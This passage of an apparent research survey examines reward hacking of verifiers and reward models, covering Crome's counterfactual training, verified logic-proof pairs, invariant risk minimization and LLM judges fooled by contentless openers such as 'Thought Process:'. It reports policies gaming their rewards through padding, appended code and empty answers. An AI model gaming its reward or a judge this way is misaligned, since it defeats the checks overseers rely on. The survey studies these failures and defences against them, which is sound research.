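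Much of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained. The researchers calculated that accuracy fell by 19.8% for Crome and 21.5% for RRM between RewardBench and reWordBench. The averages in the table imply a fall nearer 17% for Crome, but with either figure, Crome leads on altered text largely because it was already more accurate on the original text.

One of the changes that caused trouble appends the losing program to the end of the winning one, and vice versa, where the added code never runs. Crome scored 31 points below RRM on these pairs. The change resembles the exploit in which Rahman and colleagues' policy appended solved problems to failed solutions.

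The gain in reasoning also depends on the benchmark. On the mathematics questions in the newer RewardBench2, Crome scored 61.8%, below both the plain model (63.9%) and RRM (66.1%). UltraFeedback and Gemini's attributes concern the general quality of answers, and an answer can become clearer or more complete without its derivation becoming valid.

### A theorem with demanding assumptions

The 2025 version of the Crome paper also includes a theorem about why the method should work. Suppose that a response has $k$ attributes that determine its quality and $\ell$ that could serve as shortcuts, each either present or absent. Given $m$ rewritten pairs that each reverse one quality attribute, the theorem limits the error in the learned reward:

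$$\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert_2\;\le\;c\,\lVert\theta_{\text{rest}}\rVert_1\left(\frac4k+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right)$$

In this bound, $\theta$ and $\hat\theta$ are the vectors of true and learned weights for the attributes and their combinations, $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ contains the true weights outside a set of the largest ones, and $c$ is a constant. The number of shortcuts appears only inside a logarithm, so even a very large number of unknown shortcuts would do little harm.

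The theorem assumes that each rewrite is an ideal counterfactual, which changes only the chosen attribute and whatever follows from that change. It also assumes that quality attributes never influence shortcuts. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this second assumption fails in practice. For instance, when Gemini made the answer on global warming more accurate, it added an explanation of how gases trap heat, which made the answer longer. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to reward length. The researchers added the ties to counter this, but the theorem doesn't cover ties.

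Even ideal rewrites wouldn't give a neural network the same guarantee. If shortcuts never differ within a pair, the pairs contain no information about how to weight them. The theorem gives unneeded shortcuts zero weight because it assumes a fitting method that picks the solution with the smallest total weight. Crome's training has no such rule, and it also uses the original preferences, in which length may still predict approval. The 2026 version drops the theorem and leaves formal guarantees to future work.

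### Selection and preference training with Crome

To test whether Crome's scores remain reliable when used to select responses, Srivastava and colleagues sampled N responses to each of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, selected one with each reward model, and used GPT-4 to compare the selected responses. In a separate test, they measured how often the selected response complied with WildGuardTest prompts that try to elicit harmful content. The KL column gives the upper bound for best-of-N sampling, in nats.

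| N | KL bound | Crome's pick better | Plain model's pick better | Tie | Harmful compliance, plain | Harmful compliance, Crome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 28.1% | 13.9% | 58.1% | 36.1% | 34.6% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 34.3% | 17.2% | 48.4% | 38.5% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 39.9% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| 32 | 2.50 | 44.8% | 21.9% | 33.3% | 42.1% | 39.4% |

Crome and the plain model both won more often as N grew, because ties became rarer. Crome won about two thirds of the comparisons that weren't ties at every N. The results against RRM were almost the same. Crome's advantage therefore held under somewhat stronger selection but did not grow.

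The safety results are less reassuring. As N rose from 2 to 32, the responses each reward model scored highest complied with harmful requests more often, by 9.4 points with the plain model and 7.2 points with Crome. They also refused harmless requests slightly less often, which suggests that both models favour answering over refusing. If safety is the true reward, this is reward hacking under very mild optimization pressure, which Crome slowed but did not stop.

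The researchers also used Crome to choose among up to 16 solutions to each GSM8K problem. Crome consistently beat both baselines, but by at most a few points, since all the accuracies were between about 85% and 89%.

In the 2026 version, Srivastava and colleagues also trained a policy with each reward model. The reward model labelled the policy's own responses as preferred or rejected, and direct preference optimization (DPO) then raised the probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, the policy trained with Crome won 59.9% of comparisons after a correction for length, against 56.2% with RRM and 52.4% with the plain model. Without the correction, it won 78.5%, slightly less than the 79.6% with RRM. Its responses were 9% shorter than those of the policy trained with RRM, but the large gap between its two win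 rates suggests that length still accounted for part of its success.

This is more relevant to training than the best-of-N results, but it gives only the final scores on general instructions, not how Crome's reward and response quality changed during training. It therefore can't show whether a policy would eventually exploit Crome, or how well Crome would work as a reward for reasoning.

### Proofs with one verified error

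Crome depends on a language model to make clean edits, but in formal logic a program can check them. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) uses such checks to create pairs of proofs that are identical up to a known first error.

The program builds a proof by working backwards from a conclusion through rule templates, and a symbolic prover checks every step. The program then replaces one step with an error that suits the rule used there, such as treating "exactly one of these is true" as if both could be. It adds the false conclusion to the information available to the later steps and works those steps out again.

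The prover also checks that the altered conclusion doesn't follow from the facts and steps before it. If it does follow, the step isn't an error, and the program discards the example. Finally, a language model translates both proofs into English, using the same names and background story.

The following pair applies this procedure to a small problem invented for illustration. Ana is away, and four rules hold:

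1. If Ana is away, Ben is on duty.
2. Exactly one of Ben and Cara is on duty.
3. Either Cara is on duty or the archive is closed, but not both.
4. Either the archive is closed or visitors can enter, but not both.

The question is whether visitors can enter. The program introduces an error at the second step by treating "exactly one" as "both or neither".

| Step | Correct proof | Label | Flawed proof | Label |
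|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana is away, so Ben is on duty. | Valid | Ana is away, so Ben is on duty. | Valid |
| 2 | Ben is on duty, so Cara is not. | Valid | Ben is on duty, so Cara is too. | Invalid |
| 3 | Cara is not on duty, so the archive is closed. | Valid | Cara is on duty, so the archive is not closed. | Invalid |
| 4 | The archive is closed, so visitors cannot enter. | Valid | The archive is not closed, so visitors can enter. | Invalid |

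To confirm the error, the prover checks whether "Cara is on duty" follows from the rules, the initial fact and step 1. It doesn't, because they all hold when Ben is on duty, Cara is not, the archive is closed and no visitors can enter. The program therefore keeps the pair.

Steps 3 and 4 of the flawed proof apply their rules correctly to a false premise. If the program had changed only step 2, Cara would still not be on duty in step 3, and a verifier could spot the flawed proof from the contradiction without checking any inference. Because the program also recomputes the later steps, both proofs read smoothly and have the same length and layout. The verifier therefore has to compare step 2 with the second rule to tell them apart, which makes the pairs a promising remedy for verifiers that mostly check coherence, as Xu and colleagues suspected theirs did.

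### What Chi and Wang's pairs taught

Chi and Wang trained two PRMs on 20,000 of these examples, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Qwen-2.5-7B. They then used each PRM to choose among eight solutions sampled from its untrained base model. The PRM scored each solution by its worst step. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of logic and language problems.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama | Qwen |
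|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model as scorer | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best comparison model | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Majority vote | 0.574 | 0.540 |
| Chi and Wang's PRM | 0.591 | 0.615 |
| At least one of the eight correct | 0.860 | 0.800 |

The training improved both base models as scorers. One of the seven sets is HANS, whose sentences McCoy and colleagues wrote to expose shortcuts. Accuracy on HANS rose from 0.620 to 0.721 with Llama and from 0.710 to 0.780 with Qwen.

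The comparison with majority voting is unreliable for Llama. The paper reports an average of 0.574 for majority voting, but the seven scores it lists average 0.609, which would put voting ahead of the PRM. One of these scores is also impossible, because it has majority voting answering 72.0% of the time and date questions correctly when only 60.4% had a correct answer among the eight samples. For Qwen, the PRM beats the best comparison model by half a percentage point, which is too small a margin to mean much.

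Little of the improvement carried over to mathematics. On ProcessBench, the Llama model's F1 score rose from 4.1 before training to 10.0 with 5,000 examples and 19.2 with all 20,000. The PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematical solutions scored between 40 and 57, although they used a different base model. Limited transfer would follow from Joshi and He's argument, since the pairs contain only 11 types of logical error. More than a third of the examples involve misreading "exactly one", and none involves a division error or a misread question. Chi and Wang acknowledge that these error templates may not cover the mistakes that language models make in open-ended reasoning.

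Some labels penalize incomplete writing more than false reasoning. In the paper's example about a baker, the flawed proof uses a fact it never established, but the fact follows from the information given and the proof reaches the right conclusion. A human marker might accept it as an abbreviated proof. Examples of this kind make up about 4% of the training set, and another 6% repeat a step the proof has already established.

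The English translation could also introduce a shortcut. The language model is told whether each step is erroneous and asked to avoid words such as "mistake" and "unsupported". It could still phrase erroneous steps differently in subtler ways, which a PRM might learn to detect. Chi and Wang report no test for such differences. Kaushik and colleagues ran one on their own data and found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, when guessing would score 50%.

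### Outputs that the pairs leave out

Chi and Wang did not train a policy against their PRMs, so their strongest test is best-of-8 sampling. Crome's best-of-N results go up to N = 32, which corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 2.50 nats from the base policy. So few samples would seldom include the rare exploits that a policy can find over millions of attempts.

Both proofs in each of Chi and Wang's pairs are complete attempts at the problem, so the PRM never learns how to score a response that attempts nothing. The PRM also scores a response by its worst step, which adds to the risk because the same rule let Tiwari and colleagues' policy earn full reward with one harmless opening sentence.

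Crome's ties include off-topic answers, but they only require the two answers to have equal scores, not low ones. If both score 5 under an unrelated question, the tie loss is at its minimum, even if a good answer to that question would score 4. The original preferences, or pairs in which Gemini made an answer less relevant, may provide some protection, but the paper doesn't report how Crome scores an empty or off-topic response against a real attempt.

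Developers could close this gap with little effort by adding pairs that rank real attempts above empty answers, bare opening sentences and solutions to other problems. But they can add such pairs only for outputs they have thought of or already seen a policy produce.

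## Can invariant risk minimization remove shortcuts the policy has not yet found?

Counterfactual pairs help only with properties that someone thought to edit. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead trains a model on data from several sources, called environments, and discourages it from using features whose relationship to the label changes between environments. Nobody has to name the shortcut in advance, so in principle IRM could remove shortcuts from a verifier before a policy finds them.

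### How IRM works

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues introduced the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), using photographs of cows and camels as an example. Suppose that 80% of the cows in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. A model trained on the pooled photographs may rely on the grass. But the strength of that clue differs between the countries, while a cow has the same shape in both.

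IRM divides a model into a part $\Phi$ that turns the input into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction. It looks for features for which a single classifier is the best possible in every environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

Here $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. This is a bi-level problem, because each condition is itself a minimization, and it is very hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, which replaces the conditions with a penalty:

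$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

In this version $\Phi$ outputs the prediction, and $w$ is a dummy multiplier that always equals 1. The penalty is the squared slope of each environment's loss with respect to $w$. If the slope is zero, scaling the predictions up or down would not reduce the loss in that environment. A model that relies on grass will be underconfident in environments where grass is a good clue and overconfident where it is a poorer one, so the penalty applies in both. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda=0$ gives ordinary training.

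The main demonstration used Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels at random, so no model could exceed 75% accuracy by shape alone. They also coloured each digit red or green, so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

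| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM performed nearly as well as the model given no colour information. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the comparison somewhat favours IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues used test accuracy to choose IRM's settings but not those of ordinary training. When Kamath and colleagues chose both methods' settings at random, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. But choosing IRM's settings by performance on the training environments would have selected a model worse than one that gives every image the same neutral score.

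### A verifier trained on two sources

Kamath and colleagues reduce Colored MNIST to two binary features, and their version can also describe a simple verifier. Suppose the label $y$ is +1 for a correct solution and −1 for a wrong one. The feature $x_1$ is a rough check of the reasoning that agrees with the label 75% of the time. The feature $x_2$ is +1 for long solutions and −1 for short ones. It agrees with the label for 90% of solutions from source A and 80% from source B, perhaps because different models wrote them.

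Let the verifier's score be $ax_1+bx_2$. Ordinary training with squared loss on both sources gives $a=0.29$ for reasoning and $b=0.60$ for length. A long solution that fails the reasoning check then scores 0.31, while a short one that passes scores −0.31, so a policy trained against this verifier would learn to write longer solutions.

The slope that IRMv1 penalizes is, for source $e$,

$$g_e=a^2+b^2+2ab\,c_1c_e-a\,c_1-b\,c_e$$

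where $c_1$ is the correlation of the reasoning check with correctness (0.5) and $c_e$ is the correlation of length with correctness (0.8 in source A and 0.6 in source B). At the weights from ordinary training, the slope is −0.042 in A and +0.042 in B. A very strong penalty forces both slopes to zero, so their difference must be zero as well:

$$b\,(2ac_1-1)\,(c_A-c_B)=0$$

One way to satisfy this is $b=0$, which makes the verifier ignore length. Another is $a=1/(2c_1)$, but here that would require $b^2=-0.5$, which is impossible. The best remaining verifier has a weight of 0.5 on reasoning and none on length, as intended.

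This result requires a strong penalty. Ignoring length raises the total training loss by 0.314, while the two squared slopes add up to 0.0036. The verifier that ignores length therefore can't have a lower penalized loss than the one from ordinary training unless $\lambda$ exceeds about 87.

### When the penalty keeps the shortcut

The second solution exists only when the reasoning check is right more than about 85% of the time ($c_1 > 0.71$). Both slopes are then zero if $a=1/(2c_1)$ and $b^2=\tfrac12-1/(4c_1^2)$. In that case IRMv1 can keep length, because a linear penalty tests only whether one multiplier suits every source.

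Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features. The first is right 90% of the time. The second is right 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Weight on reasoning | Weight on length | Training loss, A and B | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.18 |
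| IRMv1, limit of a strong penalty | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15, 0.17 | 0.38 |

IRMv1, the practical method, relies on length more than ordinary training does. Adding sources of the same kind doesn't help, because IRMv1 produces the same weights for any number of sources in which length is right more than 72% of the time. The damage would be limited, because all three verifiers still rank a short solution that passes the check above a long one that fails it. But when every solution in a GRPO group fails the check, length alone would decide which ones the update reinforces. The failure was milder in neural networks trained on a matching version of Colored MNIST, where IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

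Limited data cause another problem, because a feature that is equally reliable in all sources will still have slightly different measured reliability in each sample. In an example by Kamath and colleagues, shifts of at most half a percentage point led the strict linear version of IRM to reject every feature. It then predicted zero for every input, and a verifier that did this would give a policy nothing to learn from.

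The number of possible shortcuts also affects how many environments IRM needs. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies data in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies between environments. In its linear model, the IRM objective recovers the right predictor only if there are more than $d_e$ environments. With $d_e$ or fewer, some predictor that uses the varying features satisfies IRM's conditions and has a lower training loss than the right one.

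Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can miss shortcuts whose combination is equally informative in every source. For instance, suppose that length is twice as informative as confident wording in source A and half as informative in source B, but their sum is equally informative in both. IRM would then accept a verifier that rewards long, confident solutions. A third source in which the sum was more or less informative would expose the problem. But a language model can respond to thousands of features of a text, and developers rarely have thousands of distinct sources.

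For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that uses only reliable features near the training data but relies on shortcuts everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is tiny because it differs from the ideal predictor on an exponentially small share of the training data. In an environment far enough from all the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained model, and if the shortcuts have reversed there, it is almost always wrong. The theorem shows that this predictor scores almost the same as the ideal one on IRM's objective, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

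### Does IRM beat ordinary training in practice?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) often hasn't outperformed ordinary training on image benchmarks. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods, including IRM, on seven image datasets, testing each method on images from a source left out of its training data. They tried 20 random settings per method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. They concluded that ordinary training with a modern network and data augmentation was as good as the best methods available. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier published result.

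Most of these datasets don't test what IRM was designed for. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that outside Colored MNIST, the sources change how the images look but probably not how they relate to labels. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) argues that validation images from the training sources contain the same shortcuts as the training images, so using them to choose settings can lead researchers to pick the wrong model and may have lowered many of the reported scores.

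The same problem would arise with the two-source verifier. On held-out solutions from sources A and B, the verifier from ordinary training would be right 85% of the time and the one that ignores length would be right 75% of the time, so a developer who chose $\lambda$ by that test would turn the penalty off.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report much better results for IRM on text. Their study covers three ways in which a shortcut can arise:

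- The label produces it. The researchers inserted words such as "moon" and "sun" that usually matched the label.
- A hidden common cause affects both the label and the inserted word.
- Selection creates it. The researchers kept mostly those examples in which some existing feature agreed with the label.

They tested each kind on three tasks: judging whether a book review is helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling romances from thrillers by their plot descriptions. The shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label in one training environment than in the other, and the test environment reversed the correlation. Each cell gives test accuracy with ordinary training, then with IRMv1.

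| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by the label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| Hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

The film result under selection is closest to the verifier example because the shortcut in both is length. Romances were long and thrillers short in 70% of one training environment and 90% of the other, and the test set contained only short romances and long thrillers. IRM also worked against a shortcut the researchers had not inserted, the link between gender and profession in short biographies. Across ten pairs of professions, IRM raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% when the link was reversed.

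The evidence is weaker for shortcuts with a hidden common cause. In the search that Grunenwald and colleagues ran to choose $\lambda$, ordinary training beat every IRM setting for this kind of shortcut, on all three tasks and at every level of label noise. They nevertheless write that IRM consistently did better. IRM also seems less useful when labels are clean. In the same search, with no label noise, ordinary training scored 80.7% on news with inserted words, and IRM at the chosen $\lambda$ scored 73.3%. The researchers also chose $\lambda$ by accuracy under the reversed shortcut, which a developer could not measure for a shortcut that is still unknown.

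Shortcuts that carry meaning were harder to remove. In one experiment, film reviews mentioned Morgan Freeman mostly when they were positive and Adam Sandler mostly when they were negative. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 18.6 points under ordinary training and 4.9 points under a strong penalty. But the 4.9-point average combines a drop of 14.8 points on negative reviews with a gain of 5.1 points on positive ones, so the model still responded to the names. The penalty also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9% to 71.6%. Words such as "therefore" might cause similar trouble in a verifier, because they contribute to sound reasoning as well as correlating with it.

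All these experiments trained only a single linear layer on top of a small language model with fixed parameters. Developers usually train far more of a verifier, which leaves more room for the deceptive solutions that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe. The researchers also built the environments so that the shortcut would vary across them, and it may not vary that way across natural sources. Grunenwald and colleagues cite work by Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) in which IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and more when they were designed to differ in a known bias.

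### Penalizing a shortcut by name

If developers already suspect a shortcut, they can penalize it without collecting several sources. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a property $Z$ if

$$f(X(z))=f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

where $X(z)$ is the text as it would have been if $Z$ had the value $z$ and nothing else had changed. A verifier with this property would give a solution the same score however long its author had made it.

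Nobody observes the alternative versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues look for consequences that ordinary data can reveal. If $Z$ is length, one version of their penalty compares the scores of long and short solutions separately among the correct solutions and among the wrong ones:

$$\sum_{y}\mathrm{MMD}\big(P(f\mid \text{long},\,y),\;P(f\mid \text{short},\,y)\big)$$

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between two distributions. A simpler version compares long solutions with short ones, regardless of label.

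The right version of the penalty depends on why the property is correlated with the label. According to Veitch and colleagues, the simpler version suits cases where the text determines the label and a hidden common cause links the label to the property. The conditional version suits cases where the label shapes the text, or where selection creates a purely spurious link. In one task based on product reviews, the simpler penalty was the wrong choice and made the model's predictions more sensitive to irrelevant changes in wording.

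The conditional penalty seems safer for verifiers of reasoning. If hard problems lead to both longer solutions and more mistakes, a perfect verifier will score long solutions lower on average. The simpler penalty would penalize this difference even though it is accurate. The conditional penalty would be zero, because a perfect verifier gives all correct solutions one score and all wrong ones another.

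Even a conditional penalty of zero doesn't guarantee invariance, because the penalty compares distributions of scores, not individual solutions. Suppose adding a closing checklist raises the scores of half the wrong solutions from 0.2 to 0.6 and lowers the other half from 0.6 to 0.2. The distribution is the same with and without the checklist, so there is no penalty, but a policy could still learn to add the checklist only where it raises the score. Tie pairs like those in Crome avoid this problem by comparing scores one pair at a time, although they need clean examples that differ only in irrelevant ways.

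### The policy creates its own environment

With IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues seek low worst-case error across every environment where the label's average dependence on its causes stays the same, however much other features change. In one of their examples, a non-causal feature takes the value one million. A policy that pads its solutions creates an environment of this kind, and a verifier that completely ignored length would withstand the padding.

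Such a verifier is hard to learn from a few fixed sources. IRM is usually applied where the test environment doesn't depend on the model, but in reinforcement learning the verifier's scores determine which outputs become more common. If developers remove one shortcut, the policy moves towards whichever remaining error the verifier scores highest.

The equation for the two sources shows that errors can remain when length is equally informative in both. In that case $c_A=c_B$, the condition no longer restricts $b$, and the weights from ordinary training have no penalty. In experiments by Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM likewise reduced to ordinary training once the shortcut was equally strong in both environments.

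Suppose that solutions ending with an assurance that every step is correct are right 80% of the time in both sources, and those without one are wrong 80% of the time. IRM can discard length, but the best verifier that ignores length gives the assurance a weight of 0.49 and the reasoning check 0.35. A solution that fails the check but includes the assurance then scores 0.14, while one that passes without it scores −0.14, so the policy would learn to add the assurance. If this had no downside for the policy, every solution would soon include one and the reasoning check would again determine the ranking, so the lasting harm comes from shortcuts that replace reasoning.

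Some exploits appear in none of the sources. If no training solution consists of random characters, neither the loss nor the penalty limits how the verifier scores one that does. Rosenfeld and colleagues' deceptive predictor would also fail on solutions far from the training data, and there is some evidence that policies produce them. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that in its reward model's internal representations, responses that hack the reward consistently lie far from those of the starting policy, while normal responses from trained policies stay close. That model learned human preferences, so the pattern may not hold for every verifier of reasoning. By contrast, the models in the text experiments had already seen the inserted words and reversed correlations in training.

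Developers could add the policy's own outputs as another source. This would help only after the policy had begun to produce the exploit, and only if someone could label those outputs correctly.

### Gaming and improvement

A policy can earn a higher score from a verifier by reasoning better or by cheating. Research on strategic classification studies the same choice among people who adapt their behaviour to a decision rule. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, give the example of an employer who favours programmers with many open-source contributions. The rule makes applicants more skilled if contributing builds skill, but if skilled people merely tend to contribute more, applicants can pad their records without improving.

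In Miller and colleagues' model, each person chooses the change that maximizes their score minus the cost of that change. Training with a KL penalty has a similar form, with divergence from the starting policy as the cost. Miller and colleagues define improvement as the average rise in the true label after people respond, and they classify a rule as gaming if it produces no rise.

The true label rises only when one of its causes changes. A rule that rewards a non-causal feature can still produce improvement if the easiest way to get that feature involves changing a cause. In one of their examples, the rule uses only an effect of the true label, but people change both the cause and the effect because that takes less effort than changing the effect alone. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues found that a reward for "Certainly" did much less harm than one for "python", because "Certainly" usually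 came with an honest attempt.

Miller and colleagues then show that finding rules that produce improvement requires causal knowledge. Suppose someone knows which variables have a direct causal link but not the direction of each link. They also have a procedure that, for any choice of label and costs, either finds an improving rule or reports that none exists. They can test a link between V and W by making W the label and letting people change only V. An improving rule will exist if V causes W, assuming some change in V can raise W, but not if W causes V. Testing each link this way reveals every direction, which observational data alone generally can't do.

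Miller and colleagues say that the result is not in itself a hardness result, and experiments can supply the missing knowledge. Verifier developers are well placed to run these experiments because they can alter a step and have a prover check the consequences, as Chi and Wang did. In mathematics, the definition of a valid proof already determines what should count, and the difficulty is training a network whose judgments match it.

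It is less clear whether habits such as checking one's work cause solutions to be correct. Correct solutions may contain more checks because checking catches mistakes, or because strong models both check more and make fewer mistakes. In Shihab and Afrin's work, wrong solutions scored well after checking steps were added, which suggests that rewarding the habit itself is risky.

*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) presents a learning method that accounts for how people will respond to a classifier and how their responses will change the true label. A verifier trained this way would need a forecast of the policy's behaviour, which IRM doesn't produce.

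A limited search of preprints found no study that trained a verifier of reasoning with IRM and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Chi and Wang's work came closest, but it used counterfactual pairs instead of environments and included no reinforcement learning. Researchers have run reinforcement learning against reward models trained with other invariance penalties. The evidence on IRM itself comes from image and text classifiers, none of which was tested against a policy optimized to exploit its mistakes.

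## Do verifiers trained on counterfactual or contrastive examples hold up in reinforcement learning?

Few studies have trained a policy against a verifier or reward model that learned from counterfactual or contrastive examples, and most of those studies concern general chat. Srivastava and colleagues tested Crome only with best-of-N sampling and DPO. Chi and Wang ran no reinforcement learning with their first-error pairs. The closest evidence on reasoning comes from language-model judges trained to reject empty answers.

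### Removal, delay and resistance

Better training can help against reward hacking in three ways. It can remove an exploit, so that the verifier rejects something that used to fool it. It can delay exploitation, so that the policy still exploits the verifier, but only after more optimization. Or it can make the verifier resistant, so that the policy fails to find any exploit, including kinds the verifier was never trained to reject.

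In the three-outcome model, removal, delay and resistance differ in Δ, the exploit's score minus the correct answer's score. Removal lowers Δ to zero or below for one exploit, while delay lowers it but leaves it positive. Resistance requires Δ to be zero or below for every response the policy can reach.

To establish removal, researchers only need to score the old exploit again with the hardened verifier. To establish delay, they need to continue a run past the point where the ordinary verifier failed, until the hardened one fails too. To establish resistance, they need long runs with several random seeds and a measure of true reward that doesn't come from the verifier.

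### How a judge came to reward two words

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered an exploit when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub. The judge, a general-purpose model called Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a KL penalty of 0.01. The run made one pass through the questions with four responses to each, or about 120,000 responses in all.

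During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and nearly all of the rest with similar openers. The judge accepted about 90% of these responses. Gupta and Joshi list the run among the clearest collapses in their survey.

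Tiwari and colleagues' policy had converged on almost the same kind of opening sentence. Their PRM checked for wrong steps, and the sentence contained none. The judge here only had to compare an answer with a reference, but it was given no answer.

To find out how many judges share this weakness, Zhao and colleagues collected ten responses without content, of which four were a blank space or a punctuation mark and six were openers such as "Solution" and its translations. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five benchmarks, three in mathematics and two of general questions. The general-purpose judges were told to answer no if a solution was incomplete. The table shows how often judges accepted these responses, on average and for the worst combination of response and benchmark.

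| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| general-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The general-purpose models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better or worse. Zhao and colleagues trained the judge Master-RM to close the loophole.

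### What 20,000 opening sentences added

Master-RM extends the training data of Multi-sub RM, a judge that another team made by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 responses with yes-or-no labels from Qwen2.5-72B. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 of the same questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. A typical one describes the task as finding the mode, median and average of some donations. They labelled all of these sentences "no" and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined 180,000 examples. Each of the 20,000 questions therefore appears once with a full response and once with only an opening sentence. None of the ten test responses is in the training data.

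The fix didn't make the judge too strict. Master-RM agreed with human annotators about as well as Multi-sub RM did. Its Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

But most of the protection came from ordinary training. Multi-sub RM was trained without the 20,000 negatives, and it accepted only 1.1% of the empty responses, compared with 12.6% for the base model. Part of that difference may come from the different instructions in their prompts. On four of the five benchmarks, Multi-sub RM's average acceptance rate was already 0.1% or less. The added negatives mattered mainly on the fifth, NaturalReasoning, where they cut the average from 5.2% to 0.7%. Multi-sub RM's training labels came from the same model that had failed as a judge, but they were for the outputs of an ordinary policy, which probably contained few empty responses for the labeller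 to get wrong.

In mathematics, changing the prompt worked about as well as training. When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the reference answer, without the question, its average acceptance rate fell from 87.6% to 0.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 2.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems. They suspect that large models tend to solve the question themselves and then compare their own answer, instead of the policy's, with the reference. On NaturalReasoning, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

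Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes was unreliable. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's acceptance rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%.

All of these results are for fixed responses. Zhao and colleagues plot the collapsed run beside one that didn't collapse but don't name the judge used in the second run, and Gupta and Joshi classify the repair as tested only offline. It is therefore unknown whether a policy trained against Master-RM would learn to answer questions or find another way to fool it. Training the same policy against Multi-sub RM and the smaller Master-RM would isolate the effect of the 20,000 negatives, since the two verifiers share a base model and differ only in those examples.

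### New strings against the repaired judge

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested Master-RM against kinds of exploits it had not been trained on. They searched automatically for short strings that a policy could plausibly write and that fool six general-purpose judges, then tried the strings on specialized judges. The table shows the share of questions on which at least one string in a set fooled the judge when the string replaced the whole response. The last column gives results on a benchmark of questions from many subjects.

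| Strings | Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' ten | Multi-sub RM | 0.00% | 0.55% | 0.00% | 0.63% |
| Zhao and colleagues' ten | Master-RM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.02% |
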